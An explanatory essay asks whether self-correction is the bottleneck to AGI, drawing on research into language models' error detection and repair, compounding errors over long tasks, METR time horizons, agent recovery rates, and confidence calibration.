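# Whether self-correction is a bottleneck to general intelligence in AI systems

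## What self-correction, metacognition and a bottleneck are

FINAL Bench tests whether large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can find and fix errors in their own work. SeaWolf-AI stated the test makers' main conclusion in *FINAL Bench Released*, a 21 February 2026 post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face: "The bottleneck to AGI is not knowledge or reasoning — it is self-correction."

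The Korean start-up VIDRAFT (2026) built the benchmark with Ginigen AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, the ability to match people across the whole range of cognitive tasks. If self-correction is a bottleneck to AGI, developers who now pay for larger models and more training data would do better to work on finding and repairing errors. Forecasters who want to know how close AGI is should then focus more on how well models correct their own mistakes than on how many exam questions they get right. If self-correction is not a bottleneck, this advice would misdirect money and attention.

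*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain and could work in almost any operation that now needs a human. Shane Legg coined it again in 2001 for a book whose definition included "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". That definition makes something close to self-correction a requirement for AGI, so no experiment could show that AGI is possible without it. Current definitions differ in which tasks count, how well a system must do them, and whom it is compared with. For example, outscoring the median adult on every kind of task is a much lower bar than outscoring 99 in 100 adults.

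### Where a model can mend a mistake

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and numbers. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and picks one, often the most probable. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. It cannot delete tokens it has already written, and they continue to influence the ones it picks next.

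Suppose a model is asked how many pencils there are in 17 boxes of 24. It writes that 10 × 24 is 240, that 7 × 24 is 158, and that the total is 398. But 7 × 24 is 168, so the total should be 408. The model's final addition is correct, but its answer is wrong because of the earlier mistake.

The model might correct this mistake within the same response. Right after 158, it could write that the figure looks wrong, work out 140 + 28, and continue with 168. Reasoning models have room for this because their developers have trained them to write out a long chain of working before they answer. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models often show reflective behaviour and that this supports higher accuracy, though flawed reflection can also entrench an error. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) tested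 the ability directly by cutting off a chain of working just after its first wrong step and letting the model continue. The error counted as recognised if the next step declared a mistake, and as corrected if the step after that was right.

The model gets a second chance to correct itself after it has finished and answered 398, when a new prompt presents the question and the answer and asks for a review. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used three prompts: one for an answer, one for feedback on it, and one for a new answer based on that feedback. Some later experiments skip the feedback step and just ask for a revision. Neither method's extra prompts add any facts about the pencils.

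Correction can also start with an outside check, a source that does not depend on the model's own judgement. For example, a calculator returns 408, a teacher marks 398 wrong, or a program fails a test.

Self-correction means that a system finds and fixes errors in its own output. It is intrinsic when the system has no outside information from tools, tests, human hints or other models. Intrinsic self-correction can happen within a response or on a second pass.

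Experimenters can give a model outside help without meaning to. Huang and colleagues found that some earlier reports of success had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising, so right answers were never at risk. GPT-3.5's score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with the key, but fell to 74.7% after two rounds of review without it. These results come from 2023 models, and newer ones have done better on some tasks, but asking a model to revise only when its answer is wrong still gives it a hint.

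Huang and colleagues also asked why a model that can correct its answer unaided did not give the right one to begin with. Part of the answer is that checking can be a different computation from producing, and sometimes an easier one. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) compares this to human memory, where a person may fail to recall a name and still recognise that a suggested one is wrong. In the pencil example, 7 × 25 is 175, so 7 × 24 must be 7 less, and 158 cannot be right. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found especially consistent gains from a second pass on logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find and simple to check.

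### Metacognition, and why noticing is not fixing

Metacognition is knowledge of one's own thinking and the ability to monitor and control it. The knowledge part covers what a system knows about its own strengths and limits, for example that it often makes mistakes when multiplying two-digit numbers. This idea goes back to the psychologist John Flavell's work in 1979.

The standard account of the other two parts, monitoring and control, comes from *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990). It divides thinking into an object-level, which does the work (here, the multiplying), and a meta-level, which keeps a running model of how that work is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level to the meta-level, and it includes confidence and noticing errors. Control is the flow in the other direction, by which the meta-level starts, continues, changes or stops what the object-level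 is doing.

They also held that monitoring and control are logically independent, and described a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it. A model that writes "I might be wrong" and then submits 398 anyway is monitoring its answer without controlling it. A model that reworks every answer has control without monitoring, so it will sometimes correct a wrong answer like 398 and sometimes spoil a right one like 408.

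Nelson and Narens treated people's reports about their own minds as data with distortions to be measured. In an experiment that shows why, students studied each item until they were sure they would remember it, and then recalled 49% of the items. The same caution applies to a model's statements of doubt, which count as monitoring only if they appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones.

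AI researchers use these terms more loosely. Liu and colleagues found no agreed definition of metacognition for language models, and many papers that use the word for little more than asking a model to reflect and revise. VIDRAFT uses "functional metacognition" for observable patterns of detecting, acknowledging and correcting errors. FINAL Bench at least gives separate scores for expressing doubt and correcting errors, and SeaWolf-AI links this distinction to Nelson and Narens.

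Experiments show this split. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* that models were poor at finding logical mistakes but could often repair them once told where they were. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured the steps separately on school arithmetic. GPT-3.5 flagged 81.5% of its wrong solutions and repaired 26.8%, while Claude 3 Haiku flagged only 10.1% and repaired 29.1%. A model could repair more solutions than it flagged because Li asked for the verdict and the repair in separate prompts, and a model can reach the right answer by solving the problem afresh, without having called the old answer wrong. The study is small and its models are old. It also tested detection only on wrong solutions, so a model inclined to call everything wrong would have scored well.

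Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, 7,227 trivia questions and had it judge its own answers. It accepted 98% of the right answers, but also 68% of the wrong ones. When it flagged an error, it changed the answer 97% of the time, but only about 28% to 40% of the changed answers were right. In this setting, the model's control was nearly perfect but its monitoring was patchy. Even when it revised an answer that was wrong, the new answer was usually wrong too, probably because the model did not know the right one.

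So a successful repair needs both metacognition and enough object-level knowledge or skill to produce a better answer. This makes self-correction less distinct from "knowledge or reasoning" than the slogan suggests. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) found in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* that which of the two was lacking varied with the task and the model.

### Three readings of "bottleneck"

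The texts published with FINAL Bench use "bottleneck" and similar terms in more than one sense. *FINAL Bench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls metacognition "a prerequisite for AGI", and the leaderboard text claims that without this capability "no system can achieve AGI". Both statements describe metacognition as a necessary condition. The release post also points to low scores for repairing errors, which suggests that self-correction is the weakest ability of today's models. Another leaderboard page puts the phrase "sole bottleneck to AGI" beside a figure for how much of a score gain came from error recovery. That sounds like a claim that improving self-correction would raise overall performance more than improving anything else.

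A factory line helps to separate these. eCampusOntario's *The Bottleneck Phenomenon and Its Impact on Process Capacity* describes a workshop that makes tote bags in four steps: cutting takes 4 minutes a bag, stitching 7, fitting zips and lining 10, and inspection and packing 5. In a seven-hour day the zip station can finish 42 bags, so the workshop makes 42. Faster stitching would only leave more half-made bags waiting for zips. The zip station is the bottleneck in the textbook sense, used in Gershwin's (2016) lecture notes on manufacturing, because it is the slowest machine in the line, and here it also has the most leverage.

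We can add a repair bench to the example. One bag in ten comes out faulty, mending it takes 20 minutes, and every mended bag is sound.

| Station | Minutes per bag handled | Sound bags a day if this station alone worked twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting | 4 | 42 |
| Stitching | 7 | 42 |
| Zips and lining | 10 | 60 |
| Inspection and packing | 5 | 42 |
| Repair bench | 20 | 42 |

The repair bench is now the slowest station. It may also be necessary, because without it the workshop would make only about 38 sound bags a day and lose an order from a buyer who insists on 42. Yet doubling the bench's speed would add nothing, since only about four bags a day reach it. Cutting is just as necessary, and it is the fastest station. The workshop would still gain most from speeding up the zip station.

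The answer also depends on how many bags are faulty. If six in ten needed mending, the bench could keep up with only 35 bags a day, and doubling its speed would lift output to 42. *Bottlenecks in Production Lines with Rework* (Biller, Li and colleagues, 2008) showed that a bottleneck can move in this way when the quality of the parts changes, even if the machines stay the same. By the same logic, self-correction could matter much more on tasks where a model often makes errors than on tasks where it rarely does.

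The leverage reading is the one to test, because it is the only one of the three that developers could use to decide where to direct further effort. Treating a bottleneck as a necessary condition doesn't single out any one ability. Burnell and colleagues point out that a system lagging behind people in any of the ten cognitive faculties they list, which include metacognition, would fall short of human generality, so all ten would be bottlenecks. If a bottleneck is instead the weakest ability, it may have little effect on the system's overall performance.

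Engineers have a precise form of the leverage reading. Kuo, Lim and Meerkov (1996), in *Bottlenecks in serial production lines*, define the bottleneck as the machine to whose own production rate the whole system's performance is most sensitive. If G is a model's overall performance and a₁, a₂ and so on are its levels of ability, then self-correction is the bottleneck when

∂G/∂a(self-correction) > ∂G/∂a(j) for every other ability j,

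which is to say that a small improvement in self-correction, with the rest held fixed, raises G more than a small improvement in anything else. Kuo and colleagues conceded that even in a factory nobody can measure these sensitivities on the running line or calculate them efficiently. With language models there is a further difficulty. Machines share a unit, parts per hour, while no common unit exists for knowledge, reasoning and self-correction. A fair comparison would have to set equal effort or equal cost against the gain in performance, and a low score on a test of self-correction does not supply that.

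## How errors add up over a long task, and what correction changes

The mathematical case for correction comes from an argument against language models. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, holds that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed". LeCun (2024) put those words on a slide for a talk at Harvard, and PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated them in New York in September 2025. "Auto-regressive" is the technical term for writing token by token. Suppose that each step has a probability e of going wrong, that errors are independent, and that nothing later in the text can repair them. The probability of getting through n steps is then

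P(success) = (1 − e)ⁿ

which shrinks exponentially as n grows. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, give the usual illustration: with an error rate of 1%, a chain of 100 tokens is right only about 37% of the time. At 500 tokens the figure is under 1%. In posts that the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, LeCun accepted that training can make e smaller but denied that it can remove the problem, and he favours a different kind of model altogether.

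Now let the system catch and repair a share c of its errors in time. Only the remaining share, 1 − c, still does damage, so the effective error rate is e(1 − c) and

P(success) = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

With e fixed at 1%, success depends on the share repaired as follows.

| Share of errors repaired | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 37% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |
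| 50% | 95% | 61% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |

Repairing nine in ten errors lets a system that would almost always fail a 500-step task finish it more often than not. The bottom row would be the same for a system that repaired nothing but made one error in 1,000 steps instead of one in 100. The error rate and the share of errors left unrepaired appear in the formula only as a product, so halving either has the same effect at every task length. Accuracy and correction are therefore substitutes here, and they tie on the leverage reading of "bottleneck". A developer should work on whichever takes fewer resources to halve, but the formula doesn't include those resources, so it can't be used to tell which that is.

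The value of correction depends on how long the task is relative to the error rate. A model that makes one error per 10,000 steps on average completes 99% of 100-step tasks without correction, and repairing 90% of its errors adds less than one percentage point. On a 10,000-step task, the same repairs raise its success rate from 37% to 90%. Correction therefore remains useful as models become more accurate, if people respond by setting longer tasks.

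Repairs also have to come in time. An agent that notices on step 40 that it deleted the wrong folder on step 12 may still fail the task. The formula leaves out revisions that damage correct work. A review that spoiled one correct step in 100 would cancel the whole benefit in the bottom row.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, drew an optimistic conclusion from the same algebra. Solving the uncorrected formula for the length at which success drops to 50% gives

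H = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e)

If errors are independent, a system with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance on a 693-step task. A gain of less than one percentage point, which might look like a plateau on a short test, therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer.

### Which of LeCun's assumptions hold

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), a post on a Stanford computer science site, grants that "the algebra is fine" in LeCun's argument that errors compound exponentially, but asks whether real systems make independent, unrecoverable errors. People have disputed this since LeCun first made the argument. In the comments on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a LessWrong forum post, one reader called it "already just empirically wrong", while another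 asked why letting a model reason to itself should stop the divergence.

The assumption of equal risk is the easiest to reject. In "7 × 24 is 158", a model could hardly get "is" wrong, and the danger lies in the number. Arbuzov and colleagues propose a formula with two error rates. A text of n tokens has k key tokens, which carry facts, logical links and references to distant context, and n − k others whose error rate is close to zero:

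P(success) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

In one measurement, about 9% of tokens in natural text depended noticeably on distant context. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer would have 90 such tokens. If each of them has a 1% chance of being wrong and the rest are always right, the whole answer is right 40% of the time. LeCun's formula, which applies the 1% error rate to all 1,000 tokens, gives 0.004%.

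That is a large difference, but the decay is still exponential. If key tokens stay at 9% of the text, a 10,000-token answer has 900 of them and succeeds about once in 8,500 attempts. The paper's gentler curves require the number of key tokens to grow more slowly than the text, or to stop growing. Arbuzov and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and concede that nobody has yet measured k and both error rates on the same benchmark.

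The assumption that errors are independent also fails, sometimes in ways that help the model. When errors differ from one attempt to the next, a developer can sample several answers and keep the most common one. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a gain of 17.9 points on school mathematics from this method, which removes errors without requiring the model to detect them.

Within a single long output, dependence between errors tends to lower accuracy. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) examined repetitive tasks on which accuracy drops sharply, typically between 10 and 300 items, far below the amount of text the models can take in. Independent errors would produce a steady exponential decline. The paper explains the steeper fall with a statistical model in which an error at one position affects accuracy at the others. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of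 Errors in Transformers*, trace such failures to small inaccuracies in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens. These inaccuracies add up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula has only two adjustable numbers and closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of tasks, with some exceptions. Raju and Netrapalli present this account as an alternative to the view that such failures show a collapse of reasoning.

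### When earlier errors lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested how accuracy changes over a long task, using work so simple that neither missing knowledge nor bad planning could explain a failure. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so an early mistake did not make every later turn count as wrong.

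All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But for the best model in the first group, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then compared accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, smaller models still did worse than at the start, which suggests that the length of the text was a cause. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that models are trained to produce likely continuations, and after a run of mistakes another mistake is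 likely.

On this evidence, e is not constant, because each error left in the text raises the risk of error on later steps. Correcting an error therefore helps more than the formula predicts. But correction may not remove all of the added risk, since the original mistake stays in the text. The experiment did not test whether a mistake still does harm after the model has visibly corrected it.

Reasoning models did not show this effect. With reasoning mode switched on, Qwen3 models stayed accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues found no references to earlier answers in the models' working, which suggests that self-correction was not the reason. The set-up also removed the working from previous turns, so each turn started fairly fresh. Cutting old history out of the conversation helped ordinary models as well, whereas prompting them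 to verify their answers did not fully solve the problem. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing the task, may also have contributed. At least part of the reasoning models' advantage therefore came from ignoring old errors, which works only if the new step does not need the old answer.

The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written working, even very large models managed no more than six. With written working, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. GPT-5's result implies roughly one uncorrected error per 10,000 steps. That figure excludes any errors the model caught in its working, so it doesn't show how much of the result came from making few errors and how much from correcting them.

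Longer tasks can lower accuracy from the first steps. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two open reasoning models the same problem at two lengths and compared their accuracy on the steps both versions shared. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the shared steps. The longer version's prompt contained longer lists, which seemed to account for the largest part of the drop.

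### Time horizons and half-lives

Unlike adding up numbers, real work has no steps of fixed size. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled contractors attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR records how long the successful attempts take. An AI agent tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve of its success rate against human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks rather than the agent's working time, and agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do.

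METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress then sped up. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. By May 2026, METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks were now too short to test the best models.

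METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, puts the time horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, and the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

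The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks in the suite it used before November, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A tenfold increase in human time also doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Horizons also vary with the kind of work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's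 measure with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 and 41 times as long as the horizons the companies found.

If an agent can do an 8-hour task, why can't it do a 16-hour task by doing one 8-hour stretch after another? Toby Ord of Oxford University proposed an answer that resembles LeCun's formula. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work, as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Its success rate on a task of length t would then be

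P(success) = 2^(−t/T)

where T, the half-life, is the 50% time horizon. An agent with even odds of getting through Monday's work would have one chance in four of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

Under the model, the horizon for 80% success should be 0.32 times the horizon for 50%. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord judged close enough given the noise. For 99% success the predicted ratio is about 1 to 70, so an agent with a 40-hour half-life would be that reliable only on tasks of about 35 minutes. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks, that failing any one of them can fail the whole task, and that agents were "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes".

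People's success rates fell more slowly. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate would predict 6%. This may be because people are better at repairing failed subtasks, but Ord pointed out that a mixture of strong and weak workers would produce the same pattern even if each had a constant failure rate.

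Ord has since changed his mind about AI agents. Zhao quotes his 2026 conclusion that their failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on", and cites curve fits by Hamilton that support it. In those fits, a value of 1 means a constant failure rate and a lower value means a falling one. The value was about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. One possible explanation is that models have learned to recover from errors but people still do it better.

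Zhao proved that a flattening success curve cannot show that an agent gets better at recovering from errors, because differences between tasks can produce the same shape. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, and the agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on them, while the other half are easy, with a half-life of 8 hours. Average success is 58% on one-hour tasks and 36% on four-hour tasks. A constant failure rate that matched the one-hour result would predict only 12% at four hours. The curve flattens because nearly all the long tasks the agent completes are easy ones, even though it never gets better at recovering.

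METR's own data suggest that tasks do differ this much. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If each attempt were an independent coin toss, GPT-5 would succeed six times out of six on about one task in 64. Comparing repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations, as Zhao shows, but only if the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps on their own. In Zhao's experiments, the opening steps were harder.

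The horizon curves don't show whether agents now make fewer errors or recover from more of them. In its paper, METR attributes longer horizons mainly to "greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes", without saying how much each contributes.

### Counting recoveries in agent transcripts

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents recovered from errors in 1,259 transcripts of web browsing, document editing and work across desktop programs. Two language models marked where each error began, where the agent noticed it and where it was resolved, and three researchers checked every label. The agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors (52%). The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but the slowest took 78.

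These agents saw the results of their actions on the screen or in messages, so their recoveries were self-correction but not intrinsic self-correction. In 172 of the recoveries, the annotators could not identify any point at which the agent recognised its error. For example, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages for no reason and then pick the right product.

Three of the models worked on largely the same desktop tasks. Dividing Duan and colleagues' error counts by the number of transcripts roughly separates making fewer errors from repairing more of them.

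| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per transcript | 1.93 | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Share of errors left unrepaired | 54% | 34% | 39% |
| Unrepaired errors per transcript | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Unrepaired errors fell to a third from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5. Total errors fell by a factor of 1.9 and the share left unrepaired fell by a factor of 1.6, so accuracy contributed somewhat more than repair. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 repaired a smaller share of its errors than Sonnet 4.5 but made fewer, and it ended up with a similar number unrepaired. Greater accuracy can therefore make up for weaker repair in real agents, as it does in the formula. The split between accuracy and repair is approximate because an agent that took fewer steps would have had fewer chances to err. All three models are also well behind the current frontier.

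Duan and colleagues also compared recovery with the final result in 727 transcripts that contained errors. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Fixing only some of the errors brought no visible benefit, much as LeCun's assumption that errors are fatal would predict. But agents completed about a fifth of the tasks in which they left errors unfixed, so some errors were harmless. Agents that recovered from every error still left 40% of tasks unfinished, so repairing the errors that annotators could see was not always enough. The comparison cannot show that recovery caused the successes, because easier tasks probably produce errors that are easier to fix.

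In contrast to self-conditioning, agents that had recovered from one error then recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of later errors of other types. A mistake the agent has repaired may serve as a useful example for the next one, though some types of error may simply be easier to repair every time.

Small models do much worse. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) used another model to judge Qwen3-8B's transcripts on two tests of tool use. Qwen3-8B made errors in 19.5% of its steps and later recovered from 18.7% of those errors. It corrected every error in only 14.2% of the runs that contained any. An agent this error-prone has plenty to gain from better recovery, but it would also gain from making fewer errors.

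Agents that try to recover from an error rarely just repeat the same action. *Agent-Diff* (2026) classified recovery attempts in 3,625 runs on office-software tasks. In 86.8% of them the agent broke the task into smaller steps, in 79.8% it looked up the correct value, and in 12.1% it retried the same action. These figures cover only runs with a visible recovery attempt, so they don't show how often agents fail to try.

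The share of errors that an agent repairs also depends on the software around the model. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) presented models with identical tool failures in two ways. In one, the error message appeared where the tool's output normally goes. In the other, the software removed the failed call and put a note about it in the user's turn. When the fault was temporary and the right response was to try again, Qwen3-32B did so in 32% of conversations with the ordinary message and 92% with the note. For Gemma 4 12B, the figures were 12% and 95%. But when the right response was to stop, Qwen2.5-7B did so every time after the ordinary message and only 30% of the time after the note. Adding one sentence of guidance brought that back to 100%. The same kind of sentence raised Qwen3.5-9B's retry rate from 30% to 97% for temporary faults reported in the ordinary way.

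## Knowing when an answer is likely to be wrong

An agent that clicks the wrong button usually gets an unexpected screen, but a model that gives the wrong year for a treaty gets no such sign of its error. It will only revisit the answer if its own processing marks it as doubtful. Researchers measure this kind of monitoring by recording a model's confidence in many answers and checking which were right.

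### Calibration and sensitivity

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. When a calibrated model is 70% confident, it is right 70% of the time. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a tester sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

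ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the total. An ECE of 0 is perfect.

Sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). For each confidence cut-off, the curve plots the share of right answers above the cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect separation.

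Suppose two models answer the same ten questions and each gets seven right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in each of the seven right answers | 70% | 95% |
| Confidence in each of the three wrong answers | 70% | 90% |
| Average confidence | 70% | 93.5% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.235 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but it has no sensitivity because all 21 pairings of one of its right answers with one of its wrong ones are ties in confidence. A user can estimate from its confidence how many answers are wrong, but not which ones. Model B is badly overconfident, but its three least confident answers are its three errors. If each model had time to recheck only three answers, model B would find all its errors, while model A would have to pick at random and would find 0.9 errors on average.

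Sensitivity therefore matters more for self-correction, and it is also harder to add afterwards. A developer who has seen model B's record can rescale its percentages to match its accuracy without changing the order of the answers. Rescaling cannot help model A, because model A gives every answer the same score.

AUROC tends to rise with skill at the task, even if monitoring is no better. Psychologists separate the two with a measure called meta-d′. It builds on d′, a measure of how well someone tells right options from wrong ones. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed link between confidence and correctness. If the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 1, confidence reflects all the information that went into the answer. A model with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1 has a ratio of 0.5, so its confidence reflects only some of that information. A ratio above 1 means that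 confidence draws on information that the answer did not, as when a person realises a mistake just after speaking.

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends using meta-d′ for AI systems wherever possible, but warns that recent work has challenged whether the ratio is independent of skill. The ratio is also undefined for open-ended answers. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) therefore measured how much information confidence carries about correctness, using four models and 224,000 trials. The amount differed by a factor of 1.98 between models, and accuracy did not predict it. Earlier versions of the paper reported that confidence was less informative in more accurate models, but most of that effect came from a scoring method biased by answer length.

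### Ways to read a model's confidence

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) first measured a model's confidence using the probabilities it computes for its next token. When a question has lettered options, the probability of "B" can serve as the model's confidence in option B. The largest models tested, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated in this format, though less so when "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

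Confidence is harder to measure on open questions, because the model's probability is split between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Kadavath and colleagues avoided this by having the model propose an answer, asking it whether that answer was true or false, and measuring the probability it gave to "True". They also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer correctly. Models trained to do this on trivia could partly predict which arithmetic and coding problems they would solve, but the probabilities they gave were poorly calibrated on these new tasks.

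Token probabilities are less useful with many of today's models, partly because some companies do not release them. Moran and Whiting (2026) also point out in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* that a reasoning model's written working largely determines its final answer, so the probability of the final token is weak evidence of whether the working was sound.

Asking the model to state a number avoids both problems, but the stated number is often too high. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examined a model trained to forecast events. Forecasts it gave with 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those with 75% confidence were right only 44% of the time. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes text) and predicts whether the answer is right. The probe's ECE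 was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence, so the activations contained better information about the model's accuracy than its stated confidence did. However, engineers have to add the probe and train it on questions with known answers, so its success doesn't show that the model can use the same information unaided.

A fourth method infers a model's confidence from what it does. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon compares this to revealed preference, the economist's practice of inferring what people want from what they buy. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and abstaining scores 0. Answering scores better than abstaining on average only if the chance of being right is above 75%, so a model that answers must be at least that confident. This assumes that the model is trying to maximise its points and is indifferent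 to risk.

These methods often disagree, partly because they measure different things. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested four models without reasoning mode. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and rated its confidence. Later, it saw each of its answers and chose whether to show it to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. But stated confidence was considerably better at predicting whether the model would choose to show its answer.

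Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities explained. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but its ability to predict whether the answer was correct fell to near chance. The same gap appeared in four reasoning models. A stated confidence of 90% may therefore reflect the model's readiness to commit to an answer more than a 90% chance that the answer is right.

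### How informative confidence is in recent models

Cacioli's *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) is the widest comparison, covering 33 models and 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style test of many subjects. Each model gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. AUROC ranged from 0.498 (chance level) for Google's tiny Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. Confidence was most informative on applied and professional subjects, averaging 0.750, and least informative on formal reasoning (0.655) and natural science (0.662). Mathematics and science are also the fields where people might most hope a model could catch its own mistakes.

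The first version of the atlas reported an AUROC of only 0.530 for OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B and described this as an anomaly in the model's monitoring. Cacioli later found that the software had failed to extract a confidence figure from 980 of the model's 1,500 responses and had filled in 50 for each. Without those values, the model's AUROC was 0.800.

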